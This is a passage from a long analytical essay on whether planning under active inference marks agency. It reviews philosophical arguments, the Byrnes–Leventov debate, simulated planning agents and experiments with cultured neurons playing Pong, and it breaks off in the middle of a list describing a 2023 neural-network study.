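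That second line is much more useful for the question of agency. The 2009 mountain car had one expected trajectory and followed it, whereas a planner with even two candidate policies has to select between them, however short its horizon.

| Work | Without the decisive feature | With it | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston | Selection among competing systems | Selection among one system's possible futures | Kind, with degrees of thickness |
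| Kirchhoff and colleagues | Mere active inference, as in coupled pendulums | Modulation of the link with the environment | Kind |
| Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy | Anticipatory regulation of the body | Comparison of alternatives | Kind |
| Friston and colleagues | Shallow model | Deep model | Degree, though one trajectory versus several would be a difference of kind |

### Agents that do not seem to plan

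*E. coli* finds food by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps swimming. If not, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Many biologists would call this the behaviour of a simple agent, although the bacterium never predicts where a tumble will take it. Much human action also seems to happen without planning. A table tennis player returning a smash has no time to compare possible strokes, yet the return is plainly her own action.

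The best reply for skilled action is that agency is a capacity, which a person keeps even when not using it. The player can think of another tactic if her usual return keeps failing, and she may have deliberately chosen her style of play years ago. This reply does not work for the bacterium, which has no such capacity. Someone who holds that agents plan must either count the bacterium as an agent to a very small degree or deny that it is one.

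One can consistently deny that a system that never plans is an agent, but this may only be a decision about how to use the word "agent". Friston describes agency as the apparent capacity to act independently and to make choices that depend on beliefs formed through experience. A learner that never plans can fit this description. For example, a learner might keep a probability distribution over how much reward each action tends to bring, update it after every attempt, and take the action with the highest expected reward. Its choices depend on beliefs formed through experience, but it does not predict the state that an action will lead to. So even if planning is enough for agency in Friston's sense, his argument does not show that agency requires planning.

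Regardless of which one we call an agent, the learner and the planner would behave differently if the reward moved, just as the two mountain cars would.

### Planners that do not seem to be agents

The route finder in a phone plans, but few people would call it an agent. It compares thousands of possible journeys, predicts how long each will take and picks the best. If planning were enough to make a system an agent, the route finder would be one.

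Friston's argument concerns systems that infer what their own actions would bring about. It arguably doesn't apply to the phone's route finder, which predicts what would happen if a driver turned left but leaves the turning to the driver. That reason for excluding the phone doesn't extend to a driverless taxi controlled by the same program, because the taxi predicts the results of its own turns and then makes them. The taxi's planning may be no better than the phone's, so if the taxi is an agent and the phone is not, the difference lies in the connection between plan and action.

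Another possible answer is that agents also act to reduce uncertainty, while an ordinary route finder treats its map as correct. But engineers can add this to a self-driving taxi too. If the taxi scored its routes by expected free energy, it might take a detour to check whether a bridge was open. Anyone who still denies that the taxi is an agent must think it lacks something other than planning.

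### Whose preferences they are

The taxi seems to lack any preference of its own about where it goes. A passenger enters the destination, and the company decides how to weigh speed against comfort. Likewise, the designer of the maze agent gave food a weight of 2 and shocks a weight of −2. If the two numbers were exchanged, the agent would seek shocks just as efficiently, and it would keep operating either way.

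*The Problem of Meaning*, a 2022 paper on artificial agency, connects having a stake in the outcome with the way living systems maintain themselves. In its account, one component of a system enables another when its actions produce the conditions that the other needs to keep working. For example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, which supply the oxygen that the heart uses. If every component depends on others in this way, the system as a whole produces and maintains itself, although it can also break down. The paper models these relations with nested Markov blankets and adaptive active inference. It also discusses an objection by Nave, who rejects using Markov blankets to model how organisms produce themselves through metabolism.

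The taxi has no organization of this kind. It can run out of charge, and its designers can make it prefer a full battery, but it does not build or repair the battery. On this view, an artificial planner has no preferences of its own because nothing it does keeps it in existence the way eating keeps an animal alive.

The usual reply is that animals did not choose their preferences either. Evolution gave them hunger, much as a designer gives a program its weights, so preferences can belong to a system even if they came from outside it. This seems right about origin, but the paper's point is about what depends on the preferences. An animal that stopped preferring food would soon die, while the maze program would keep running if it lost its preferences.

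Tying preferences to survival is awkward, however, because some preferences that seem fully a person's own do not serve it. Stamp collecting does nothing to keep the collector alive, and a hunger striker acts against her own survival. These preferences might still count because they developed in a living being with a stake in other things. Survival would then explain why the being has preferences at all, but not what makes a particular preference its own. Planning does not explain this either, since a planner uses its preferences in the same way wherever they came from.

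### Calling any behaviour planning

More generally, if any behaviour can look like planning under some choice of model and preferences, we learn little about a system by calling it a planner. Friston and colleagues give the example of a lectern. If we ascribe to it the belief that doing nothing is the best way to persist, its behaviour fits perfectly.

Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues for instrumentalism, the view that the models in this literature are tools of the scientists who study organisms rather than something the organisms themselves have. An astronomer can likewise use equations to predict a planet's position without supposing that the planet solves them.

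The best answer is to require more than a fit with behaviour. Friston and colleagues separate three cases: systems that only behave as if they computed with beliefs, systems whose behaviour is easier to explain by treating them as computing, and systems with internal states that represent something. Requiring more than the first would exclude the lectern, since talk of beliefs adds nothing to an explanation of it. They do not say exactly where the first case ends, because that would take a full theory of computation.

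A planner has parts that represent possible actions, parts that represent their predicted results, and a process that compares those results. If someone changes one predicted result inside the system, its choice should change accordingly, even though the outside world is the same. In the maze program, altering the predicted reliability of the cue changes how often the agent visits it. The same test can't be run on a lectern, because it contains no predictions. Van Es's argument is a good reason not to infer that a system plans from the fact that a planning model fits it, but it doesn't rule out evidence from this kind of test.

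### Byrnes and his critics

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, makes a related complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that the human cortex predicts its sensory inputs and learns from its errors, but he objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. He argues that the principle is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, so it cannot imply anything that might have been false. He imagines a simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment, which would have no use for a model of different possible surroundings and would not evolve one. The principle would still apply to this organism, so it cannot imply that organisms learn such models.

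Byrnes accepts that a statement can be true by definition and still be useful. He gives the example of Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries in the laws of physics. It is pure deduction, but physicists run into it whenever they work on certain practical problems. He has never had this experience with the free energy principle. He illustrates the problem with a quiz about a thermostat, asking, for example, what happens if its spring is sticky or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater comes on. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller can see that a sticky spring will let the temperature swing more widely, but thinking of it as a system that "predicts" a constant temperature only makes the question harder.

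Byrnes objects that using "prediction" for what both a weather-forecasting computer and a thermostat do obscures the ability that matters most in the cortex, which is to build explicit models and consult them in order to plan. The computer produces a signal now that should match a different signal later, and its makers correct its model when the two disagree. A thermostat does neither. Byrnes and Friston therefore agree that planning is important, but they disagree about whether a theory that begins with what all persisting things have in common is a good way to explain it.

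A few days later, Roman Leventov (2023) answered point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He defends the principle as a general framework that he thinks should be especially valuable for discussing future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. He argues that it gives clear meanings to words such as "goal", which becomes a belief about the future. But he concedes that the principle alone is not a theory of agency, because it concerns only beliefs about the present. In his view, active inference adds the assumptions that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it selects actions to minimize expected free energy with respect to those beliefs. He finds the published argument that derives these assumptions from the principle unconvincing, and prefers to say that the principle inspired active inference.

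This concession removes much of the disagreement, since both men now attribute agency to the added assumptions. But in the comments under the original post, Byrnes asked for an example of something that keeps itself intact but is not an active inference agent, and suggested a room with a thermostat. Leventov replied that calling the thermostat an active inference agent would be unhelpful but not incorrect, because active inference generalizes feedback control. If so, the two assumptions don't exclude thermostats, and "active inference agent" cannot mean a system that plans. To keep the assumptions informative, Leventov would have to require that the system actually compares actions by their predicted results.

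In another reply, Jeff Beck says that the purpose of the research is to find a good definition of an agent. He compares it with the effort to define sets precisely, which exposed an unnoticed contradiction in mathematicians' intuitive idea of a set. Reinforcement learning describes an agent by its beliefs and its rewards, but Beck objects that behaviour does not distinguish between them. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may think rain is likely, or think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Beck would rather define an agent by the statistics of the observations and actions that cross its boundary.

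Such a definition could classify agents by what they do, but it would not single out those that plan, because the two mountain cars would have much the same statistics on a familiar hill. Byrnes answers that if he understands a robot's algorithm, he can predict what it will do without defining belief. He is right that we should look at the algorithm to decide whether the robot plans.

In December 2024, Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, or expect something without wanting it, and that he had never seen the active inference literature deal with this in a way that made sense to him. This is a serious problem for the reflex models, in which expecting the arm to rise raises it. Planning models can handle it better because they keep predictions and preferences in separate distributions, so the maze agent can expect a shock without wanting one. The literature calls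 both distributions beliefs, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Predictions and counterfactuals

Authors in this field often say that planners have counterfactual beliefs. In his work on causation, Judea Pearl uses the word for something more demanding. He separates three types of question, which for the doctor's two options are:

- **Association:** how often do patients who receive the treatment recover?
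- **Intervention:** what would happen if the doctor gave this patient the treatment?
- **Counterfactual:** this patient received the treatment and recovered, but would she have recovered with rest?

A planner needs answers to the interventional question. It predicts the outcome of each action while all of them are still open. The counterfactual question starts from what did happen and asks about a past that did not, and a model that answers every interventional question correctly may still not answer it. Here are two possible populations of patients:

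| How the patient would respond | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with either option | 20% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the treatment | 60% | 80% |
| Recovers only with rest | 0% | 20% |
| Recovers with neither | 20% | 0% |

In both populations, 80% of patients would recover with the treatment and 20% with rest. A doctor who plans by these figures will make the same choice in each, and expected free energy will be the same. The populations differ, but nothing in the planner's model can distinguish them. Among patients who took the treatment and recovered, a quarter of those in population A (20 out of 80) would have recovered with rest anyway, and none of those in population B would have.

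So the planning in active inference is interventional. Friston says he uses "counterfactual" in the limited sense of what has not yet happened. Sophisticated inference adds predictions of what the agent would come to believe, but these too concern actions the agent could still take.

An agent that learns only by watching can also fall short of interventional prediction. Suppose that half of all patients have a severe form of the illness and half a mild form. Treatment cures 70% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones, while rest cures 10% and 30%. The averages over all patients are the familiar 80% for treatment and 20% for rest. But suppose an experienced doctor treats nine in ten severe cases and only one in ten mild ones. An agent that learned from her records, without knowing who was severely ill, would find that 72% of treated patients recovered and 28% of those who rested. It would underestimate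 how much the treatment helps, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. To plan correctly, it would have to record severity or assign patients to treatment or rest at random itself.

The distinction also matters for Friston's step from planning to consciousness. Friston says that a system with beliefs about future outcomes can ask "what if", and that this ability explains how people come to wonder about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like us but have no experience. But when a planner asks "what if", it is considering actions it could take. To wonder what an unconscious version of oneself would be like, one has to suppose that a present fact about oneself is false, and no available action would make it false. A system could predict the results of all its actions without being able to suppose that such a fact is false.

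Regret and blame also depend on the stronger kind of question. A doctor reviewing a patient's death wants to know whether a different choice would have saved that patient, and the success rates of the two options do not settle that. If being an agent includes being answerable for particular choices, an agent must be able to think about what would have happened had it chosen differently, but a system can plan well without that ability.

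## Simulations that compare reactive and planning agents

Researchers can read a simulation's code to see whether an agent compares possible futures before it acts. They can also remove that comparison and see which tasks the agent then fails.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) divides behaviour into three classes and simulates agents of the second and third. Neither agent is reactive, so the paper does not directly test planning against reacting.

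### Reactive, "sentient" and "intentional" behaviour

| Class | How the agent chooses | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | From a set point or a table, without anticipating what it will observe | A thermostat |
| Sentient | Softmax of −G | Insects, possibly |
| Intentional | Softmax of −G − H | Mammals, possibly |

In these simulations, G is the expected free energy of the next step only, and a "policy" is a single move rather than a sequence of moves. H penalizes moves that take the agent off the path to an intended state.

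An intended state is a hidden state in which the agent expects to end up, and it specifies only where the path should finish. The preferences in G instead concern observations and apply at every step.

Friston and colleagues define all these words narrowly. "Sentient" ordinarily means able to feel, but they use it to mean only that an agent chooses actions by their predicted sensory consequences. They say it remains to be seen whether the same approach could account for subjective experience. Yet their conclusion describes sentient agents as "aware of the consequences of their actions", and nothing in the definition supports "aware". Their definition of "intentional" is just as far from ordinary use. They write that a baby could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states.

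Friston and colleagues used "intentional" differently in 2020, when they suggested that a simulated visual search planned by expected free energy might account for "intentional behaviour" better than handwriting produced by reflex. Under the 2023 definitions, that search would be sentient but not intentional, because it had no intended state.

The first two classes also don't correspond exactly to reacting and planning. Friston and colleagues count KL control as reactive, but a KL controller plans in the ordinary sense, since it chooses actions by comparing the states it predicts they will lead to with the states it prefers. Unlike their sentient agents, it ignores ambiguity and assumes that it knows its present state.

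### Working backwards from the goal

Inductive planning produces H. Suppose a robot in a hall has to get to the garden. From the hall it can go to the kitchen or the cellar, and the kitchen has a door to the garden. The cellar door locks behind anything that goes in. The robot can also stay where it is.

The calculation starts from the garden. It collects every place from which the robot could be in the garden after one move, then every place from which it could be there after two, and so on:

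| Moves left | Places from which the robot can be in the garden in time |
|---|---|
| 0 | Garden |
| 1 | Garden, kitchen |
| 2 | Garden, kitchen, hall |
| 3 | Garden, kitchen, hall |

The hall first appears in the row for two moves, so the garden is two moves away. After its next move, the robot must therefore be in one of the places in the row for one move, and the only one it can reach is the kitchen. Every other move gets a large penalty. Suppose the penalty is 7 nats, and the robot expects to learn something in the cellar, which gives the cellar the lowest G:

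| Move from the hall | G | H | Probability without H | Probability with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the kitchen | 2.0 | 0 | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| To the cellar | 1.0 | 7 | 50.6% | 0.2% |
| Stay | 1.5 | 7 | 30.7% | 0.1% |

Without H, the robot shuts itself in the cellar about half the time, whereas with H it almost always goes to the kitchen. H also penalizes staying in the hall, even though a robot that waited one step could still reach the garden. Because H penalizes delay as well as dead ends, the agent takes a shortest path. If several moves lie on shortest paths, G determines which one the agent takes.

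The method takes little computation because it treats each transition as either possible or impossible instead of working with probabilities. A transition counts as possible only if some action brings it about with a probability above a small threshold.

This shortcut can mislead the agent when moves can fail. Suppose the kitchen door opens only one time in ten, while a side passage leads from the hall to the garden in three moves and never fails. If the threshold is below 10%, the kitchen still counts as one move from the garden. Because of H, the robot then goes to the kitchen, where it needs ten attempts on average to open the door. Friston and colleagues accept that inductive planning suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of what leads to what.

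*Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* by Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, the version published in *Neural Computation* in 2025, keeps the three classes but calls the method "inductive inference".

### Pong with and without an intended state

The first test imitates the experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, in which neurons grown in a dish controlled the paddle in a game of Pong. In the simulation, a ball moves diagonally around a board 5 squares wide and 6 high. The paddle is one square wide and can move one square per step. Whenever the paddle misses the ball, all 30 of the agent's sensory channels receive random input.

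The agent's model contained a cycle of 40 hidden states that follow one another in a fixed order, and a second set of states that the agent could move left, move right or leave alone. The model did not specify which observations any of these states would produce, or that the second set controlled a paddle. The agent had to learn this by counting which observations went with which states. But if the ball simply reverses direction at each wall, its path on this board repeats every 40 steps, so the researchers had already given the model a cycle of the right length.

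In a run of 512 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, the agent missed every ball for the first 150 steps and then began to produce rallies of one to seven hits. It had no preference for hitting the ball, but it learned that the states in which it had missed led to unpredictable observations. This ambiguity gave those states a high G, so the agent avoided them when it could.

Because the agent looked only one step ahead, it could avoid a miss only at the last moment. This worked much less well on a board 8 squares wide and 4 high. If the ball reverses at each wall, it returns to the bottom of the first board after ten steps, at most two columns from its last bounce. On the second board it returns after six steps and may be six columns away, so the paddle sometimes has to start moving immediately. The agent took about twice as long to learn this board, and its rallies lasted only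 one to four hits.

Friston and colleagues then gave the agent a set of intended states, those in which the paddle hits the ball. After about a minute, it produced rallies of four to six hits on the same board, and after about three minutes it played fluently.

These figures overstate the difference a little, because the two runs differed in length. The run without intended states lasted about two minutes and the run with them about four, and the fluent play came in the second half of the longer run. Over the first two minutes, rallies reached up to four without intended states and up to six with them. Friston and colleagues show only one run for each case, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

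### The maze and the Tower of Hanoi

In the second test, the agent first had to explore a maze of 100 squares. It could see only whether its current square was white or black, and it preferred white. Because every unvisited square offered information, the agent covered the whole maze in 256 steps and did not return to familiar squares until it had seen the rest.

The researchers then gave the agent a target square as its intended state. When the agent preferred white to black by odds of about 3 to 1, it took a short cut across a black square. At odds of about 55 to 1, it took a route of about 20 steps on white squares only. The stronger preference removed moves onto black squares from the table of possible transitions, so the backward calculation did not include them. Strong enough ordinary preferences can therefore limit how an agent pursues its goal.

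The third test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves pieces between towers to reach a target arrangement. This version had four coloured balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents that already knew the rules attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. One preferred observations that matched the target, and the other had the target arrangement as its intended state.

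The first agent solved problems that needed up to four moves but failed on those that needed five or more. Arrangements score better when they resemble the target, so it could solve the shorter problems by improving the resemblance one move at a time. This approach has trouble when a player has to lift a correctly placed ball to free the one beneath it, which makes the arrangement look worse for a while. The second agent solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight or more moves.

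Both agents had a planning horizon of one step, meaning they scored only their next move, but the second agent's backward calculation covered up to 64 moves. An agent can therefore take distant consequences into account without searching forward through them. The calculation took milliseconds, whereas a forward search over eight moves with five options each would involve 390,625 sequences.

### Different goals as well as different methods

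In Pong, the more successful agent was given states to aim for, while the other had no goal. The improvement could have come from the goal, from working backwards from it, or from both. An agent that preferred hits but looked only one step ahead would have helped to separate these effects, as would one that preferred hits and searched six steps ahead.

The agents in the Hanoi comparison were more closely matched, because both knew the target. But one represented the target as a set of preferred observations and the other as a hidden state, and only the second could use a method that looked beyond the next move. An agent with preferences over observations can also work backwards, as dynamic programming for expected free energy does, and might have solved the same problems without H. If so, it would be sentient by Friston and colleagues' definition and behave just like an intentional agent.

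Friston and colleagues make a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. They did not test any reinforcement learner. They argue instead that the agents never received a reward, and write of the Pong agent with intended states that "no reward or cost is being optimised". But they also describe the method as assigning a high cost to states off the path.

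A model-based reinforcement learner could make the same choices in the house if it received a penalty of 1 for every move until it reached the garden. The garden would then have a value of 0, the kitchen −1 and the hall −2, while the penalties in the cellar would never stop. The learner would go to the kitchen because that is the neighbouring place with the highest value. Friston and colleagues reply that they define goals as states, whereas reinforcement learning defines goals through a reward function. But a reward function can be defined over states, as this one is.

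Their argument is stronger for the Pong agent without an intended state. A standard table of action values needs a reward signal, and this agent improved without one. However, the researchers chose to have noise follow a miss. If they had put the noise after hits instead, the same agent would have learned to avoid the ball. The noise gave the agent the same information as a reward, and a reinforcement learner rewarded for predictable input could have used it too. The simulation shows that an agent can learn Pong by avoiding ambiguity, but other methods might also explain the same play.

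### Planning against learning from experience

*On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) compares a planning agent with a reactive one. The planner uses dynamic programming to compute expected free energy. Paul and colleagues regard inductive planning as a generalisation of this scheme. The reactive agent uses counterfactual learning, which builds a table linking each state to the actions that have worked there.

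The name is confusing, because this agent predicts nothing when it acts. It looks up its present state and draws an action from the table. The learning happens through a quantity called risk, Γ. The agent strengthens or weakens the link between a state and the action it took there in proportion to

1 − 2Γ

The factor is −0.8 at a risk of 0.9, which weakens the link, and +0.8 at a risk of 0.1, which strengthens it. Risk rises to 0.9 at the start and after a dangerous action, then falls towards zero, faster the sooner the agent reaches its goal. Paul and colleagues derive the rule from variational free energy, but the result works much like a table of action values.

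They tested both approaches on two tasks in which the agent could see the state directly:

| | Cart Pole | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move a cart to keep a pole upright | Find the goal among 900 states |
| What makes it hard | Reacting in time | A shortest route of 47 steps, against about 9,000 if the agent moves at random |
| Better agent | Counterfactual learning | Planning |

In Cart Pole, Paul and colleagues halved the permitted range of the pole and cart after 100 episodes. The reactive agent stayed ahead, and its performance improved. They suggest that more frequent failures gave it more feedback, but say the improvement needs further investigation. They attribute its overall advantage to the task, which calls for quick correction rather than strategy. That may be too general, since engineers also balance poles with controllers that predict several steps ahead.

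In the maze, the planner found its way within ten episodes, while the reactive agent needed many more. But the reactive agent did no planning, whereas the planner's computation grew in proportion to its planning horizon. Paul and colleagues call this a trade-off between data and complexity, in which an agent can make up for less experience with more computation, or the reverse.

### An agent that does both

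Their third agent combined the two. For each state it kept a number β between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and chose actions by

P(action) ∝ P_experience^(1−β) × P_planning^β

Suppose planning assigns a 90% probability to a left turn and 10% to a right turn, while experience assigns 20% and 80%. With β at 0.5, the agent turns left 60% of the time, and with β at 0.25, 38% of the time. The agent then compares the entropy of the two distributions. Planning has the lower entropy (0.325 nats against 0.500), which means it is more decisive, so β rises.

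This rule selects the method with the higher confidence, even when that method is wrong. An agent that had practised for months in one building could keep relying on its habits after someone had moved the doors. Links weaken after failures, which should eventually correct this.

Paul and colleagues tested adaptation by starting agents in an easy maze, whose shortest route was four steps, and moving them to the 900-state maze after 300 episodes. The agents had planning horizons of 5, 25 and 50 steps. The horizon made little difference in the easy maze, where all three learned the route within ten episodes. In the hard maze, the agent with the longest horizon learned fastest and chose most confidently.

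The route lengths may explain this. A horizon of 5 steps covers the easy route but only about a tenth of the hard one, while a horizon of 50 steps covers both. From the start of the hard maze, an agent that looks 5 or 25 steps ahead can't plan as far as the goal, so it has to rely on experience until it gets closer.

Even with a horizon of 50, β never rose above its starting value of 0.5. The agent came to depend more on experience than on planning, and planning mainly sped up the learning. This fits the trade-off, because a route the agent has walked hundreds of times no longer needs planning. An agent that can plan may therefore be acting from habit when someone observes it.

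### Longer horizons in a continuous game

Most of these tests use small boards and a short list of states. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) built a harder version of Pong in which the ball and bat can be anywhere and time advances in sixtieths of a second. In each trial a ball falls once, and the agent has to get the bat under it. The ball falls straight down at a constant speed in the first of three scenarios, straight down at an unknown speed in the second, and at a 35-degree angle to either side at an unknown speed in the third.

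At every step, the planning agent generated between 100 and 400 random sequences of bat movements. It predicted each one's outcome, picked the sequence most likely to end in contact and carried out its first action. The agent knew how the ball and bat moved, so Kaul and colleagues scored plans by preference alone, without information gain.

They compared planning horizons of 20, 60 and 100 steps, or about a third of a second, one second and 1.7 seconds. (Their description of the method gives 10 steps for the shortest.) Longer horizons let the agent move the bat into place earlier and catch more balls, especially in the third scenario, where it had to infer both the ball's speed and sideways movement.

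The agent's only preference was for a signal of contact between bat and ball, which helps to explain this result. That signal is close to zero whenever the two are far apart. If the ball won't arrive within the planning horizon, the agent predicts almost no contact under every plan and gives them all nearly the same score. A preference for being underneath the ball would have given the agent something to aim for earlier, and might have reduced the benefit of looking further ahead.

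When the agent had more plans to choose from, it coped better with noisy observations, and small changes to its chosen movements affected the score less. Kaul and colleagues found that 300 plans gave the best compromise between catches and computing time.

The baseline agent estimates where the ball will land and steers towards that point. Although it makes this prediction, it is reactive in the sense used here because it never compares its own possible movements. It missed more balls as the noise and difficulty increased, while the performance of the planner with a long horizon and enough plans declined less.

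Planning might not be the only reason for the difference. The baseline acted on its single best estimate of the ball's position and speed, while the planner averaged over its uncertainty about them. Comparing the planner with a reactive agent that also accounted for this uncertainty would show how much of the difference came from looking ahead. An agent can also combine the two approaches. The Pong agent in *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* first estimates where the ball will cross the paddle's line and then scores possible paddle movements.

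A long horizon is of little use if the agent misjudges the present. Kaul and colleagues tested another planner that saw the game as an image and used a neural network to locate the ball and bat. With 300 plans and a horizon of 100 steps, its catch rates on a 32 by 32 image were:

| Image | Easiest scenario | Hardest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 67% |
| 5% black-and-white speckle | 39% | 12% |

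Both rows used the same planning method. The network had trained on speckle of at most 0.5%, so its position estimates became unreliable with heavier speckle, and the agent planned from the wrong starting point. Each figure comes from about 30 trials, so differences of a few percentage points between settings mean little, but these drops are much larger.

In a further test, Kaul and colleagues restored the information gain term. A hidden friction field slowed the bat, and the agent's estimate of the friction rose from 0.25 to the true value of 0.35 during the trial. They take this as evidence of a drive to learn about the environment, but they report no comparison with an agent that lacked the information gain term. Any agent that moved the bat and updated its beliefs would have received some evidence about the friction.

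Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With 300 plans, a horizon of 100 steps and 150 steps per trial, the agent runs its model about 4.5 million times to catch one ball. The experiments with images took three days on four graphics processors.

### Planning in larger steps

An agent can look further ahead for the same effort if each step of its plan covers more ground. The agent in Rangarajan and Rao's *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) uses this idea to plan a route first from region to region and then from square to square.

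A successor representation is a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each state in future, starting from each state it might be in. Later visits count for less. Suppose an agent walks through three rooms in a row and stays in the last, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. From the first room, its expected visits are 1 to the first room, 0.9 to the second and 8.1 to the third. (The last figure is 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 and so on.)

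In matrix form, with T for the probabilities of moving between states, I for the identity matrix and γ for the discount, the table is

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

The agent evaluates a starting state by multiplying its expected visits to each state by that state's score and adding up the results. If being in the third room is worth 1 per step, starting from the first room is worth 8.1. If the reward moves to the second room, starting from the first room is worth 0.9. The agent can calculate this without relearning the successor table, whereas it would have to relearn a table of action values. But it does need to relearn the successor table if someone builds a wall, because the table stores where the agent tends to go. The table also depends on how the agent moved while learning, which in this work was mostly at random.

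Rangarajan and Rao build the second level in several stages:

1. The agent explores and learns the successor table.
2. It groups states with similar expected futures into regions, which often correspond to rooms.
3. For each pair of neighbouring regions, it learns which way to go from every square of the first in order to enter the second.
4. It learns another successor table for moves between regions, and plans with that.

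In one 9 by 9 grid with a winding path, the agent divided the 81 squares into four regions, a number the researchers had set in advance. It could then cross the grid in three large moves. Within each region it followed the learned directions, so the lower level was reactive once the upper level had selected where to go. The researchers acknowledge that a route planned this way may not be the shortest possible.

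They point out that the successor table resembles inductive planning, which also summarises where the agent could go regardless of which action takes it there. Inductive planning records whether the agent can reach the goal in a given number of moves, while the successor table records how often the agent would visit each state if it kept behaving as it did during exploration. Because the table's values are graded, they can reflect an unreliable door, but they are also affected by the agent's aimless wandering.

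Rangarajan and Rao note that expected free energy reduces to expected reward in the tasks where the agent can see its state. Success in those tasks supports planning in layers, for which reinforcement learning has long had similar methods, but provides little evidence about active inference in particular. The two quantities differ when observations are noisy. In their example of a five-room grid where one room gives unclear observations, an active inference agent would take a longer route to avoid that room.

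*From pixels to planning* combines the layers in another way, with inductive planning at the top and something like the early reflex models at the bottom. In a paddle game, the upper level predicts a path of events leading to a reward. It passes these predictions to a faster level below, which moves the paddle to the predicted position. Like the fish that swims towards food, the agent does not represent itself as the cause of what it predicts.

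*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares two kinds of agent in two navigation tasks. One kind knows its past actions, and the other has to infer them from its observations. The second kind performed comparably to the first, so planning in these tasks did not depend on a direct record of the agent's own movements.

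## Evidence from neurons in a dish and from people

Researchers have to use behaviour and recordings of neural activity to infer how living systems make decisions, because these systems have no code to read. They can control almost everything that cultured neurons sense, while people can attempt problems that require looking several moves ahead.

### Neurons connected to a game of Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) describes how a team led by Brett Kagan of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs grew flat layers of neurons on chips with about 26,000 electrodes. Some cultures began with about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others with about a million human cells derived from stem cells.

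The culture received signals about the ball through eight electrodes. The position of the active electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. The researchers designated two "motor" regions on the chip, and the paddle moved up when one was more active and down when the other was. The program corrected for differences in the regions' usual activity but did not learn to interpret the signals, so any learning had to happen in the neurons.

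The culture received different feedback for hits and misses:

| Event | Stimulation | Voltage | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | All eight electrodes together, 100 pulses per second | 75 mV | 0.1 seconds |
| Miss | Random electrodes at random times, 5 pulses per second | 150 mV | 4 seconds, then a 4-second rest |

After a miss, the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers predicted from active inference that the neurons would learn to avoid unpredictable input by hitting the ball, without any other reward.

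They compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes |
| Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons that received no information about the game | 42 | No |
| Random noise in a computer | 38 | No |

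Average rally length increased from the first 5 minutes to the last 15, with t statistics of 6.15 for mouse neurons and 10.44 for human neurons. If each session counts as one pair of measurements, the average increases were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the change across sessions. These are substantial effects, but part of the human cultures' improvement came from a poor start, because they did worse than the empty chips and the random noise in the first 5 minutes. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group.

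The p-values are probably too low. They are consistent with tests that treated every session as independent, but the 239 sessions with living players came from only 20 cultures, and sessions from the same culture are likely to be similar. The learning also did not clearly last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time.

More movement alone doesn't explain the neurons' improvement. The random-noise controller moved the paddle more than the neurons did but played no better than the other controls.

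### What the neurons learned from

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. In one condition, the researchers replaced the stimulation after hits and misses with silence, but the ball still restarted at random after a miss. In another, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only cultures with the original feedback improved over time. Those with silent feedback did better late in the session than those whose game never stopped, although the effect was smaller.

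The researchers suggest that the cultures learned more when a miss had less predictable results. Even when only silence followed a miss, the game restarted randomly, whereas the ball's path was predictable when the game never stopped. But the original feedback for misses was also twice as strong as the feedback for hits and lasted 40 times as long. A useful control would have followed each miss with equally strong and long stimulation in a regular pattern. If those cultures had learned just as well, unpredictability would not have been the cause.

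The researchers also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random stimulation. But when they adjusted for the amount of activity, entropy was even higher after silent feedback than after random stimulation, and the cultures learned less from silent feedback. They describe the results as supportive but not conclusive, and note that the entropy of neural activity need not match the entropy of the input.

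### Predicting how a network will change

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested free energy minimization with a more exact prediction. The task resembled separating two voices at a party. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 electrodes delivered mixtures of them to rat neurons. Half the electrodes copied the first source 75% of the time and the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other.

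Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had already compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. But Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the free-energy principle can arguably describe any biological data after the fact. They therefore used the early sessions to predict the later ones:

1. They fitted a simple network model to the neurons' responses in the first 10 sessions.
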